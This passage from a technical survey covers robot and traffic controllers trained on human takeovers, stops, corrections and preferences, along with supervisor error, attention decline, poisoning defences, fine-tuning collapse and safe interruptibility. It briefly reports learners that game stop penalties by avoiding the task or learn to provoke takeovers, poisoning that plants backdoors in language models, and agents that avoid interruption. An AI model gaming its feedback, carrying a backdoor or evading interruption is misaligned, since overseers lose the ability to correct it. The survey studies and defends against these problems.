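Recent robot systems combine several of these signals, usually starting with a large pretrained model. π\*0.6, introduced by the robotics company Physical Intelligence in November 2025, learns from demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts. It labels actions by their advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The model learns to produce actions that match a given label, so during deployment it can be given the label for better-than-usual actions. According to Gu and colleagues, π\*0.6 learns in separate offline phases. RL Token, a 2026 system from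 some of the same researchers, learns while the robot works, but trains only a small policy and critic on top of a frozen model.

Gu and colleagues' system has no critic. It labels each stretch of 50 actions by who performed it, the human or the policy, and trains one model on both. When the robot works alone, the system gives the model the human label, which in effect prompts it to act as if a person were in control. This lets the system learn from the policy's actions without treating them all as good examples.

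In their screwdriver task, each run has two milestones, picking up the bit and inserting it. Across 20 unassisted runs, the full system reached 32 of 40 milestones (80%). It reached 26 without the labels and 27 with only the human-controlled stretches from the session. The labels probably help because a successful episode can include the policy's mistakes just before a takeover, which the model would otherwise copy.

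Gu and colleagues' labelling rule drops any 50-action stretch that mixes human and policy actions. Each stretch lasts 1.67 seconds at the robot's 30 steps per second, so a one-second correction never appears as a human example. The system also keeps only episodes that the operator confirms as successful, so it learns nothing from failures that nobody rescued.

These updates change most of a model with three billion parameters and require eight H100 processors, which are specialised chips for training AI. Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-ResRL*, use a much smaller learner. They freeze the pretrained policy and train a small network to correct its commands:

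$$a = a_{\text{base}} + \lambda\, a_{\text{correction}}$$

The scale λ, between 0 and 1, keeps the correction small. If the network's outputs run from −1 to 1 and λ is 0.1, the network can change a command by at most 0.1 in either direction. Limiting the correction makes learning faster and lets the same network design work with different pretrained models, but a small correction cannot fix a policy that reaches for the wrong object.

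The operator's joystick also adds a scaled correction to the frozen policy's command, so she can steer against the policy without fully replacing it. If that isn't enough, she can trigger a reset, which the learner records as a failure. She also decides whether each attempt succeeded, because the camera images don't always show whether a plug is fully in its socket. Half of every training batch comes from a store of demonstrations and corrections, so her few interventions count for far more in training than their share of the robot's running time.

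Liu and colleagues report an average success rate above 95% on real robots after 1.5 hours of training, although their introduction says one hour. The robots did industrial tasks such as picking up an aviation plug and fitting it into a socket. This figure isn't comparable with Gu and colleagues' 80%, because the tasks, robots and starting policies all differ, and one figure is based on successful attempts while the other is based on milestones.

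### Signals, assumptions and failures

The choice of rule depends on what the supervisor can supply and on which assumption is safest for the task.

| Signal and rule | Main assumption | Operator's effort | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override, copied (HG-DAgger, Li and colleagues' method) | Her action is the right one | Takes control and acts well | The policy copies her errors, or learns to recover from mistakes without avoiding them |
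| Override, judged by the task's reward (HIL-SERL) | The success signal is reliable | Takes control, often over a long session | The policy learns little in the time available |
| Stop, penalised (RLIF) | A policy that nobody stops is a good one | Presses a button | The policy avoids stops by avoiding the task |
| Stop, penalised near a reference policy (RIFT) | The reference policy already contains useful information about the task | Presses a button | Stops become rarer but the task goes no better |
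| Override, given a bonus (Q-OIL) | Her actions are worth exploring, and the success signal is reliable | Takes control, but need not act perfectly | With a single critic, the policy learns to cause takeovers |
| Override, used as a comparison (OHP-RL) | Her action is better than the rejected one | Takes control roughly | A poor critic pushes the policy too far past her correction |
| Preference between recordings (BRIDGE) | Her choices reflect one stable reward | Watches two recordings for each answer | The learner credits the wrong feature of the preferred recording |
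| Actions labelled by who performed them (Gu and colleagues' system) | Human-controlled stretches are good examples | Takes control for long enough, confirms each success | Training drops brief corrections and failed episodes |

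## Checking whether the feedback can be trusted

Every learning rule in the table above assumes something about the supervisor, and a team can check some of those assumptions before it trains on her feedback. Most problems are probably unintentional, such as when she takes over late, corrects the controller badly, or stops paying attention. Supervisors also disagree with one another, sometimes for good reasons. Deliberately false feedback calls for different defences.

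### A study of real takeovers

Teegavarapu and colleagues based Q-OIL on a study of how people intervene. Eight participants, all familiar with operating robots remotely, each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three object-handling tasks with HIL-SERL. They watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse when the arm seemed to be failing or making too little progress. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and participants controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

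A recording doesn't show how good each action was, so Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a strong reference policy and critic for each task. The only reward came at success, which means that the critic's estimate for a state reflects the number of steps left to the goal. With γ = 0.99, for example, an estimate of 0.904 means ten steps and 0.818 means twenty. They then scored each action by its relative cost:

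$$\text{relative cost} = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

Here n(s, a) is the number of steps to the goal if the robot takes action a and acts as well as possible from then on, and a\* is the best action. An action that turns a ten-step job into a twenty-step one has a relative cost of 2.

The average was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations, in which a person performs the whole task. Of the stretches under human control, 83% made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30.1% ended further from the goal than they began. Across the eight participants, the critic rated the person's action above the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

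The exact figures are somewhat doubtful. A small movement in the wrong direction usually adds about two steps, one to make it and one to undo it. An average above 3 is therefore probably due in large part to dropped objects, states very close to the goal, and errors in the critic. The measure also reflects only speed, so a participant who approached an object slowly to avoid knocking it over would score poorly.

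The study also compared the moments when people took over with the moments when they didn't. The quality of the robot's current action was almost the same in both, but people tended to take over after the estimated distance to the goal had stopped shrinking or had begun to grow. If participants were told in their briefing to watch for slow progress, this result partly reflects that instruction.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the pattern into a simple model in which a person is more likely to intervene when progress over the last few steps falls below a threshold. On data it had not seen, the model predicted 61% of interventions, compared with 45% for a rule that reacts to single bad actions. But only 17.5% of its alarms matched a real intervention, so interventions remain hard to predict.

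A team that uses a programmed supervisor to choose a learning method may choose the wrong one. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods using different simulated supervisors. The supervisor that reacted to single actions, as Li and colleagues' program does, favoured HG-DAgger, while one that intervened at random favoured HIL-SERL. Only the progress-based supervisor put the methods in the same order as four real people did on two tasks.

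The study has 200,000 steps but only eight people, and steps from the same person resemble each other. The main findings held for all eight. If each person were equally likely to show a pattern or its opposite, all eight would agree only 0.8% of the time (2 × 0.5⁸), so chance is a poor explanation. But a pattern that 30% of people lack would still appear in all eight about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). The study is good evidence that poor corrections are common among people who know how to operate a robot. It can't show how common they are among hospital staff or traffic operators, who deal with real consequences and may wait hours between interventions.

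### The start and end of a takeover

Some of the poor feedback comes from the first seconds after a human takes over. *ROVE* (2026) studied a humanoid robot whose operator wears a virtual-reality headset and controls the robot by moving her body. When the policy is about to fail, the system pauses, and she tries to match the robot's pose before she takes control. Even skilled operators hesitated after taking over, pulled the hands back, or took time to get used to the robot's position.

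A policy trained to copy every correction also learned the operator's hesitation. It did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations on both tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. *ROVE* instead marks the point where the operator starts to make steady progress and trains the critic as if the robot's attempt had failed there, so the hesitation counts as part of the failure. With the mark moved back to the start of the takeover, success on the whiteboard was 50% rather than 65%, but this difference could easily be luck, since it is 10 successes against 13 in 20 test runs each.

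Operators may also wait too long to end a takeover. The automatic trigger in *AutoIntervene* also decided when the operator should give control back. After two rounds of training, the average success rate across seven tasks was 80.0%, compared with 68.6% when operators made both decisions themselves, and the operators spent about a third less time in control. The paper attributes this to people keeping control after the problem was over, which filled the training data with situations that the policy could already handle. On two of the tasks, success was slightly higher with the operators' own timing.

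Operators also differ in what they think a takeover is for. Mo and colleagues tested two reasonable habits on a sandbag-moving task: steering the arm back towards a good route to the goal, and only moving it away from danger. SILRI, an earlier method that keeps the policy close to an imitation of the operator, succeeded 66% of the time with the first habit and 30% with the second. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%. A team should therefore tell all its operators which habit to follow, because a change of staff could otherwise look like a fault in the learning method.

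### What it means when nobody intervenes

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to intervene as a comparison. The operator compares the action she would take with what she expects the robot to do, and takes over if the difference is worth the effort:

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \Phi\big(Q_{\text{hers}} - Q_{\text{expected}} - c\big)$$

The two Q terms are the long-term returns of her action and of the robot's expected action, and c is the effort of taking over. The function Φ turns the result into a probability, with 0 giving 50% and 1 giving 84%. If her action's return is higher by 2, she takes over 84% of the time when c is 1, but 16% of the time when awkward controls raise c to 3. So the same fault can produce very different intervention rates at two control desks.

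Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a real robot arm as it put a block through a matching hole. The model predicted interventions better than both a neural network trained on earlier rounds and a baseline that always predicted no intervention. They acknowledge that the model uses only the current state, which fits poorly with Teegavarapu and colleagues' finding about progress. The model also assumes that people know what the robot is about to do.

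The method also learns when the operator doesn't intervene, because it treats this as a sign that the robot's action was good enough. That is reasonable while the operator is alert. Suppose 2% of a controller's decisions are faulty. If the operator catches 90% of the faults, only 0.2% of the decisions she lets pass are faulty. If she catches half, the figure is 1%, and the learner receives five times as many bad examples labelled as good.

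### Reaction time

Drivers can be slow to take over even when the vehicle signals them to. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a research review, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The average was shorter, 1.14 seconds, in four manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers, perhaps because their drivers were expecting trouble.

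Some cars leave less time than that. In three test scenarios for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars warned the driver to take over about half a second before they left their lane. A driver who relied on the warning would probably start steering after the car had left the lane, so a log of overrides would contain no example of how to stay in it.

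A delay matters more when the controller acts more often. A robot that takes 30 steps a second takes about 82 in 2.72 seconds, so penalising only the last step before a takeover will usually penalise the wrong one. A traffic light controller that decides every ten seconds may not have made a new decision in that time. Shifting every label back by a fixed time corrects the problem only roughly, because the delay varies so much.

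*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models supervisors as intervening late because they tolerate some error. They take over only when the errors within a recent window add up to more than a threshold, so they may never respond to a small, persistent fault. If the threshold is 5 and the window covers eight steps, a policy with an error of 1 at every step triggers a takeover at the sixth step. A policy with an error of 0.5 at every step never triggers one, because eight such errors add up to only 4.

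In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices intervened at significantly different times from both intermediate and experienced operators. Novices waited for obvious signs, such as a robot stalling or coming close to an obstacle, so their timing varied less. People who knew the robot's behaviour could give it more time to solve a problem itself. The situation explained more of the variation in timing than expertise did, so a team comparing two operators should show them the same situations.

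### Declining attention

People get worse at watching for rare events as time passes, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* reports that Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s with people who watched a radar-like display, and that detection dropped markedly within the first half-hour. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that the decline typically starts within 15 minutes and can start within 8 minutes in demanding tasks.

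Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review two explanations. A tired observer may become less able to tell a target from the background, may demand stronger evidence before she responds, or both. The difference matters when her overrides are used for training. The table shows possible results for 1,000 decisions, 50 of them faulty, if the evidence she sees follows a bell curve.

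| Operator | Faults caught, of 50 | Sound decisions interrupted, of 950 | Share of interventions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 47 | 63 | 43% |
| Tired, demands stronger evidence | 25 | 1 | 96% |
| Tired, less able to spot faults | 25 | 63 | 28% |

Both tired operators miss half the faults. The one who demands stronger evidence still gives very reliable overrides, but her not overriding is little evidence that the policy acted correctly. She also intervenes 26 times instead of 110, which an engineer could mistake for an improvement in the policy. Most of the other operator's overrides are wrong.

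At the start and end of a shift, a team can give operators recordings with known faults to tell these cases apart. It can also shorten shifts or rotate tasks. The laboratory results may overstate the problem for some jobs, since Mackworth's targets were brief, while a traffic jam stays on the screen for minutes. A robot about to drop something is closer to the laboratory task because the operator has little time to notice.

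Human feedback could become less reliable as the policy improves. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how automation turns operators into passive supervisors of systems that rarely fail, and how these operators may then struggle to understand a failure or choose the right response. As fine-tuning makes faults rarer, people may therefore be less prepared to correct those that remain.

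Automatic triggers such as *AutoIntervene*'s reduce the need for a person to watch constantly. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a learned program to decide both when to intervene and what correction to make, with a person as backup. Much of the feedback then comes from another learned system, which also needs to be checked, and the person has even less to do.

### Measuring agreement between supervisors

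Having two supervisors judge the same recording shows how much a label depends on who gave it. Suppose each of them flags 50 of 1,000 steps as faulty, and 30 of those steps are the same:

| | Second supervisor flags | Second supervisor doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| First supervisor flags | 30 | 20 |
| First supervisor doesn't flag | 20 | 930 |

They agree on 960 steps, or 96%. Almost all of that agreement is about steps that neither found remarkable. Two people who each flagged 5% of the steps at random would already agree on 90.5% of them:

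$$p_e = 0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905 \qquad\qquad \kappa = \frac{0.96 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} = 0.58$$

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, puts the two supervisors' agreement a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Of the 70 steps that at least one supervisor flagged, both flagged only 30, or 43%. If the team trains on one supervisor's flags, two in five of the steps it treats as faults will be ones the other supervisor considered acceptable.

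Kappa also depends on how common faults are. If each supervisor flagged half the steps and they still differed on 40, raw agreement would again be 96%, but kappa would be 0.92. Comparing kappa between a quiet night and a rush hour can therefore mislead, so the team should also publish the four counts.

Counting individual steps can also overstate the evidence that supervisors agree, because consecutive steps can belong to the same incident. The 30 shared flags might come from 30 separate incidents or from a single one that lasted 30 steps, in which case the supervisors agreed only once. Counting incidents gives a smaller sample but reflects the amount of evidence more accurately.

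### Mistakes and differences of preference

A low kappa can mean that one supervisor missed something or that the supervisors want different things. To find out why they disagree, the team can show each supervisor the disputed recordings again a few weeks later, mixed with others. If she reverses about half of her judgements, she was close to guessing. If both supervisors stick to their answers, the team can show them what happened next and any information that one of them lacked, such as a sensor reading of approaching buses. A supervisor who then changes her mind had probably made a mistake. If neither changes her mind, they probably have different preferences.

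Real people disagree, so training on their preferences requires a decision about whose to follow, and the learning rule can determine this without anybody noticing. Suppose a tram and a crowd of pedestrians are waiting at a junction. Three of five operators would let the tram go first, and two would favour the pedestrians. The Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes a single set of preferences, fits these answers with a difference in return of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of the tram. A policy that maximises the return then gives priority to the tram every time, even though two of the five operators disagreed.

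Averaging can do worse and produce an action that nobody wanted. Suppose a delivery robot is heading for a parked van. One operator steers left, with a command of −0.5, and another steers right, with +0.5. Both routes are safe. A rule that copies corrections by minimising the squared distance chooses the command a that minimises:

$$(a + 0.5)^2 + (a - 0.5)^2 = 2a^2 + 0.5$$

The minimum is at a = 0, which leads straight into the van. The total is 0.5 there and 1 for either operator's own command, so the rule ranks the collision above both safe routes.

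Teegavarapu and colleagues found signs of such differences in their data. The final policies and the people both succeeded about 70–80% of the time, but the policies often chose different actions from the people in the same state. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute this to alternative solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. An operator sees only what the arm is doing now, so she can easily interrupt a sound grasp from the left to start one from the right.

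A policy that can represent several options avoids averaging them, as long as it commits to one for the whole manoeuvre. A traffic light cannot average two phases, but it could switch back and forth between two operators' plans and serve neither road well. The simplest remedy is a written convention, such as always passing on the left. The city has to set the rule for the tram and the pedestrians, because more feedback will not show which group ought to wait.

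### Deliberately false feedback

A supervisor could falsify feedback because of a grudge, or because she wants shorter queues on her own street. Someone else could use her account. In a fleet of household robots, many owners each contribute a small amount of feedback. A group of them could coordinate false feedback, or one person could submit it from many accounts.

Most of the published evidence concerns preferences. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analyse mathematically how many false comparisons an attacker needs to make a learner adopt a policy of the attacker's choosing, whether the attacker adds to existing data or supplies all of it. They treat learners that first estimate a reward from the comparisons separately from those that adjust the policy directly, because the same false data can affect the two differently.

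Experiments suggest that a small share of false preferences can be enough to manipulate a model. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) attacked language models with data in which 5.1% of the preferences were false. *SAFER* (2025) cites a later study in which 0.5% was enough to give a language model a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. It also cites work that manipulated models by changing 0.3% of the preference labels. None of these experiments tested a controller that runs a physical machine.

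The percentages don't carry over directly to a controller, because the amount of data is so different. In a fleet of 10,000 robots that contribute equally, 0.5% of the data comes from 50 owners. In Li and colleagues' method, each update uses only the latest episode's overrides, so a single operator could supply all the data for that update. Many systems also give corrections extra weight. If corrections make up 4% of the steps but half of every training batch, each corrected step counts 24 times as much as an ordinary one.

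Overrides offer some protection against false feedback because their effects are visible. If an operator holds a side street on red for ten minutes, her colleagues and the drivers can see the queue. But a false override also does harm before any training takes place, whereas false ratings and preferences have no effect on traffic until the next update, which makes them harder to notice.

### Defences and their costs

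*SAFER* lists several methods that filter out suspicious preference data, but they come from work on language models. The measures below mostly apply standard security and statistical techniques to controllers, and the examples are calculations rather than field results.

A provenance record shows who gave each piece of feedback, when they gave it, which version of the policy it was for, and what they could see at the time. If an account turns out to be compromised, the team can find all the feedback that came from it. Deleting that feedback doesn't undo its effect on the policy, so the team also has to return to an earlier version and train again without it. The record is also a detailed log of employees' working days, which can discourage them from intervening if their managers use it to judge them.

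Authentication, such as a physical security key, makes it harder to use someone else's account, but it does not prevent an authorised operator from giving false feedback. Logging in also takes time that an emergency may not allow, so the stop button should work for anybody. The learner should use only the stops made by people whose identity the system has confirmed.

Limiting each person's influence stops one supervisor from dominating an update. Suppose five operators supply 1,000 overrides and one of them supplies 600. To hold her share to 25%, the learner has to count her 600 overrides as about 133, which is 25% of the new total of 533. If she gave so many because she works the night shift, the policy loses most of what it could have learned about nights. A separate limit for each situation would keep more of that information, but it would give her more influence at night. Limits per account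 also fail if one person can open many accounts.

Robust aggregation combines several judgements so that a few extreme ones have little effect. If five supervisors recommend green times of 30, 32, 33, 35 and 300 seconds, the mean is 86 seconds and the median is 33. The median withstands two false answers out of five, but not three. Robust aggregation needs several people to judge the same state, whereas an override gives only one person's judgement.

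Taking the median filters out a minority's feedback whether or not it is honest. If four operators give pedestrians 20 seconds to cross and the fifth gives them 35 because she knows about a nearby care home, the median is 20. When a robot has several motors, taking the median for each motor separately can also produce an action nobody chose, just as averaging can. If three people choose the commands (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the result is (1, 1, 1), which might tip the robot over.

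Delaying the use of feedback gives someone time to review it before it changes the policy. A reviewer who checks a random 10% of entries has a 65% chance of seeing at least one of ten false ones, and a 96% chance if there are thirty, but she still has to recognise it as false. Reviewing the entries that would change the policy most is more efficient, although many small falsehoods could then pass. The delay rules out updating after every episode and postpones good corrections as well as bad ones.

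Checks against outcomes test whether the feedback led to better results. *AutoIntervene* keeps corrections only from runs that ended in success. OHP-RL gives a correction more weight when its critic rates the operator's action above the policy's. Neither check needs extra people, but both can discard good feedback. If a robot breaks a cup before the operator steps in, the run still fails even if she does everything right afterward. A critic trained on few examples of an action may underrate it.

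An outcome check is also only as independent as its measure of success. In the systems built by Gu and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, the operator who supplies the corrections also confirms whether the attempt succeeded, so she could get a false correction accepted by reporting a false success. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found that the less effort a judgement takes and the more often it is made, the less it tends to reveal about the task. It rates human judgement as the closest to what people want, but also as laborious and sometimes inconsistent.

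Measurements that the supervisor doesn't control, such as queue sensor readings, collision detections or a patient's blood glucose, can provide a check on the feedback. They work best against feedback that makes ordinary performance worse. They can miss a backdoor, which can leave every average unchanged until its trigger appears. They also miss whatever they don't measure, so a sensor that counts only cars will miss the pedestrians outside a school.

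## How online updates make a working controller worse

Even accurate feedback can lead to an update that makes the policy worse. The critic may assign wrong values to actions missing from its training data, or the new data may cover only a few of the situations the controller encounters. A supervisor's skill can also keep a fault from showing up in the data the controller learns from. An operator who knows what to look for can notice signs of most of these failures.

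### The fall when fine-tuning begins

A policy often gets worse when fine-tuning starts and can stay worse for a long time. Besides testing their adaptive method, Bozkurt and colleagues took the policy that off-policy evaluation ranked first on each dataset and spent the whole interaction budget fine-tuning it. The table shows results for four of their 16 datasets. "Medium" data come from a partly trained controller, and "medium-expert" data combine that controller's data with an expert's. As before, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the best that any candidate could have reached.

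| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | After 160,000 interactions | After 320,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 22.7 | 6.1 | 28.0 |
| Ant, medium-expert | 47.8 | 19.4 | 58.2 |
| Ant, medium | 33.6 | 22.8 | 48.6 |
| Hopper, random | 0.6 | 57.6 | 61.5 |

The fine-tuned policy scored below its starting point on seven of the 16 datasets after 160,000 interactions and on none after 320,000. Some of the seven falls were tiny, but the Walker policy fell close to random behaviour. A traffic-light controller would take 18.5 days to reach the first measurement and 37 days to reach the second. To gain about five points, an engineer would have to run a bad controller for weeks, and giving up after three weeks would mean abandoning a policy that later improved. On the Walker dataset, fine-tuning within either budget never beat the best untuned candidate.

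The problem usually starts with the critic's estimates. Conservative offline training lowers them for actions outside the records, and it can make all of them too low. Suppose that holding the main-road green has a true return of −28, but the critic estimates −60. During fine-tuning, the controller tries a worse phase, and the critic learns that its return is −40. Because −40 is higher than −60, the policy switches to the worse phase. The next day's data come from this worse policy and contain longer queues, for which the critic's estimates are even less reliable.

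An overestimate does harm more directly, because the controller has to try the overrated action before the data can correct the critic. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025) point out in *FOSP* that fine-tuning a policy trained to respect safety limits often leads to early violations of those limits and a drop in performance.

An operator would notice unfamiliar behaviour in ordinary traffic soon after the first update, and would start overriding the controller in situations it used to handle. Engineers can look for the same fault in the logs by comparing the critic's estimates with the returns that followed. A gap that widens after each update is a reason to stop updating, even if the average queue still looks normal.

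### Calibrated critics and warm starts

Cal-QL (2023), a variant of conservative Q-learning, corrects the scale of the value estimates before fine-tuning begins. Its penalty cannot push an estimate below the return that the recorded controller achieved from the same state. If the old traffic light averaged a return of −35 from that state, the estimate for holding the green stops falling at −35, so a phase worth −40 no longer looks like an improvement.

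This works less well if the learner discards the old data when it goes online. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three kinds of offline-trained policy on a simulated kitchen task without the original data. Two of them, including one trained with conservative Q-learning, fell to a success rate near zero and never recovered. The Cal-QL policy also fell but recovered, though it had difficulty improving beyond its starting level. Zhou and colleagues call a recoverable drop "unlearning" and reserve "forgetting" for damage that makes recovery nearly impossible.

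They trace the collapse to the targets in the Bellman error. The first online episodes lead to states that the records do not cover, where a conservative critic gives very low estimates. Suppose the next state is really worth −20, but the critic puts it at −60. The target for the action that led there is then:

$$-10 + 0.9 \times (-60) = -64 \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad -10 + 0.9 \times (-20) = -28$$

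The mistake carries back to the previous step, whose target becomes −67.6 instead of −35.2, and then to the steps before it. By the time the estimates recover, the policy has already moved away from its good actions. The critic's error grows on the old records but stays small on the new data throughout, so an engineer who monitors only the error on new data will see nothing wrong.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy is a warm start. The offline policy first runs unchanged for 5,000 steps. Training then begins on the new data, using an ordinary online algorithm without the conservative penalty, so the critic starts with examples of the states the current policy reaches. In simulation, performance still dipped at first but recovered quickly. On a real robot arm inserting a plastic block with pegs, success rose from 13 of 20 attempts to 20 of 20 in 18 minutes, 11 of which were the warm-up. A gap that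 large would arise by chance in the test attempts less than 1% of the time, although the result may come from a single training run. An earlier method that learned from scratch with the same records had no successes after 50 minutes.

Later work shows where warm starts fail. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, a different team from the Li and colleagues discussed so far, ran 63 combinations of task, dataset and offline algorithm. They compared the offline policy's return with the average return in the records:

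| Which had the higher return | Combinations | Better to protect the policy | No clear difference | Better to keep training on the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | 32 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The records | 23 | 1 | 3 | 19 |

A warm start was usually the better of the two methods tried for protecting the policy. But when the policy performed much worse than the old controller had in the records, a warm start could push the critic's error on those records above 1,000 and make its estimates diverge. Drawing half of each batch from the old records prevented this. A team can check for this gap with little extra work, since it already knows the old controller's average return and can roughly estimate the new policy's from a few supervised episodes.

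The same study also found that, where the records were better, wiping the network and relearning from the records often beat keeping the trained weights. That is a fair result for a simulator, but nobody can install a randomly initialised policy at a busy junction. Li, Ni and colleagues provide a way to keep the damage in view by splitting the best performance into the starting level, the deepest fall below it, and the climb from the lowest point. For Bozkurt and colleagues' Walker policy, the three published measurements give:

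$$28.0 = 22.7 - 16.6 + 21.9$$

The actual drop may have been larger, because the policy could have performed worse between measurements. A comparison of final scores would show only the gain of 5.3.

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how long recovery takes with its own method, which keeps several policies and switches between them. Across 24 simulated runs, the policy first regained its starting performance after a median of 12,000 steps, and every run did so within 38,000. At a traffic light, those steps would take 33 hours and 4.4 days, respectively. Recovery was much faster than on the Walker dataset, but the measurement stops when performance first returns to its starting level, so it would miss a later drop. The paper advises keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying aggressive updates.

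It also found that Cal-QL's drop was about four times as large when the experimenters changed the task's gravity, noise and rewards as when the task stayed the same (13.4 versus 3.4). Most tests of fine-tuning leave the task unchanged, so they probably understate the drop at a junction where traffic has shifted, which is where a city has most reason to fine-tune.

Warm starts can also be combined with human takeovers. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* to train a simulated robot to fit prefabricated windows with 2 mm of clearance on each side. The robot reached 100% success after three hours of online training, with 12 to 15 minutes of help from an installer.

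Cao and colleagues instead leave the offline policy unchanged and train a second policy beside it. At every step, each policy proposes an action, and the critic's estimates set the odds of choosing one or the other. The offline policy's action gives the controller a sound fallback, but if the critic overrates the new policy's action, the controller will usually take that action.

### Forgetting what nobody corrected

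A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so a correction in one place can change behaviour somewhere else. Even a two-parameter policy shows the effect. Suppose a traffic light sets its green time to 10 + 2q seconds, where q is the number of waiting vehicles. With five vehicles it gives 20 seconds, and the operator overrides it with 30. The smallest change to the two parameters that fits her correction is:

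$$10 + 2q \;\rightarrow\; 10.4 + 3.9q$$

With 20 vehicles, the green time rises from 50 seconds to 89, although nobody requested that change. If the training batch had also contained one record of a 50-second green for 20 vehicles, the rule 23.3 + 1.33q, where q is the number of vehicles, would have fitted both records.

An override log like the one in Li and colleagues' method contains no record of what the policy did well, so nothing in the update protects that behaviour. Jin and colleagues consider it an advantage that takeovers concentrate the data around near-failures, because the policy can learn recovery from them. This is true as long as other data, which can include their demonstrations, preserve the routine behaviour.

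Forgetting is a risk of Li and colleagues' design, but their experiments did not demonstrate it, since returns barely changed. Their tests were also poorly suited to detecting it, because a robot running in a straight line encounters few kinds of situations.

*Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) provides closer evidence. It examined policies that discard their offline data but keep imitating the actions in their new data, and found that their performance collapsed. One possible cause was the optimiser, the part of the training program that sizes each update using running averages of earlier ones, because those averages came from the old data. Resetting the averages fixed none of the six cases, which suggests that imitating narrow data caused the collapse. The new data were the policy's own actions rather than an expert's corrections, so they are similar to an override log but not equivalent.

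According to *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), forgetting is most likely when the online signal is narrow compared with the range of behaviour in the original model. The paper cites a system that learned to play Minecraft from videos and was then fine-tuned with a penalty for departing from its original policy. When its designers removed the penalty, training made some progress and then collapsed.

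Forgetting appears in situations that operators have not corrected recently. For example, after two weeks of rush-hour corrections, a controller may perform better at rush hour but draw complaints about its performance at night. An operator who sees a fault in a situation with no recent overrides, and remembers the controller handling that situation before, should report the date as well as the fault.

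### Learning under rescue

A good supervisor can make a bad policy look excellent. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut across a loading yard or a longer, safe route. The shortcut goes wrong 30% of the time, but the supervisor rescues 95% of those runs. The safe route succeeds 80% of the time, and its failures are runs in which the robot is too slow and misses its delivery window. Nobody takes over in those, because nothing seems to be going wrong. The log then shows:

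$$\text{shortcut: } 0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.95 = 98.5\% \qquad\qquad \text{safe route: } 80\%$$

A learner that scores whole runs will choose the shortcut. The shortcut succeeds only 70% of the time without the supervisor, so the update has replaced the better policy with a worse one. This can happen even if the supervisor isn't very good, because the shortcut scores higher once she rescues more than a third of its failures.

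If she rescued runs on both routes equally well, the safe route would still come out ahead, at 99% against 98.5%, but its lead would have shrunk from ten percentage points to half a point. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the learner would need about 290 runs of each route when the rates are 70% and 80%, and about 7,700 when they are 98.5% and 99%. With fewer runs, chance largely decides which route the learner ranks higher.

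Counting every rescued run as a failure restores the true success rates of 70% for the shortcut and 80% for the safe route. But it also counts unnecessary takeovers as failures, so a nervous supervisor can train the learner away from a sound policy. A penalty for each rescue works only if it is large enough. With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of c for each rescue, the shortcut has an expected reward of 0.985 − 0.285c, which falls below the safe route's 0.80 only when c exceeds 0.65.

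The problem shows up as a high success rate alongside a takeover rate that does not fall, with takeovers clustered at the same place or step of the task. A supervisor may first notice that she reaches for the joystick every time the robot enters the yard. The danger grows when managers take a 98.5% success rate as proof that the robot no longer needs her.

### What safe interruptibility guarantees

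Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied the general problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They wanted a learner that neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. In their definition, an interruption temporarily replaces the learner's policy π with another policy chosen by the operator:

$$\pi_{\text{actual}}(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\, \pi_{\text{operator}}(a \mid h) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(h)\big)\, \pi(a \mid h)$$

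Here h is the history so far, I(h) is how strongly h warrants an interruption, and θ_t is the probability that a fully warranted interruption takes effect. A learner is safely interruptible if its own policy eventually becomes the best one for a world without further interruptions, even as θ_t approaches 1.

Their illustration is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which is more useful. When it rains, a person has to bring the robot back in. Suppose that fetching is worth 10, sorting is worth 6, a wasted trip is worth nothing, and it rains half the time. Two standard learning rules reach different conclusions because they value the next state differently:

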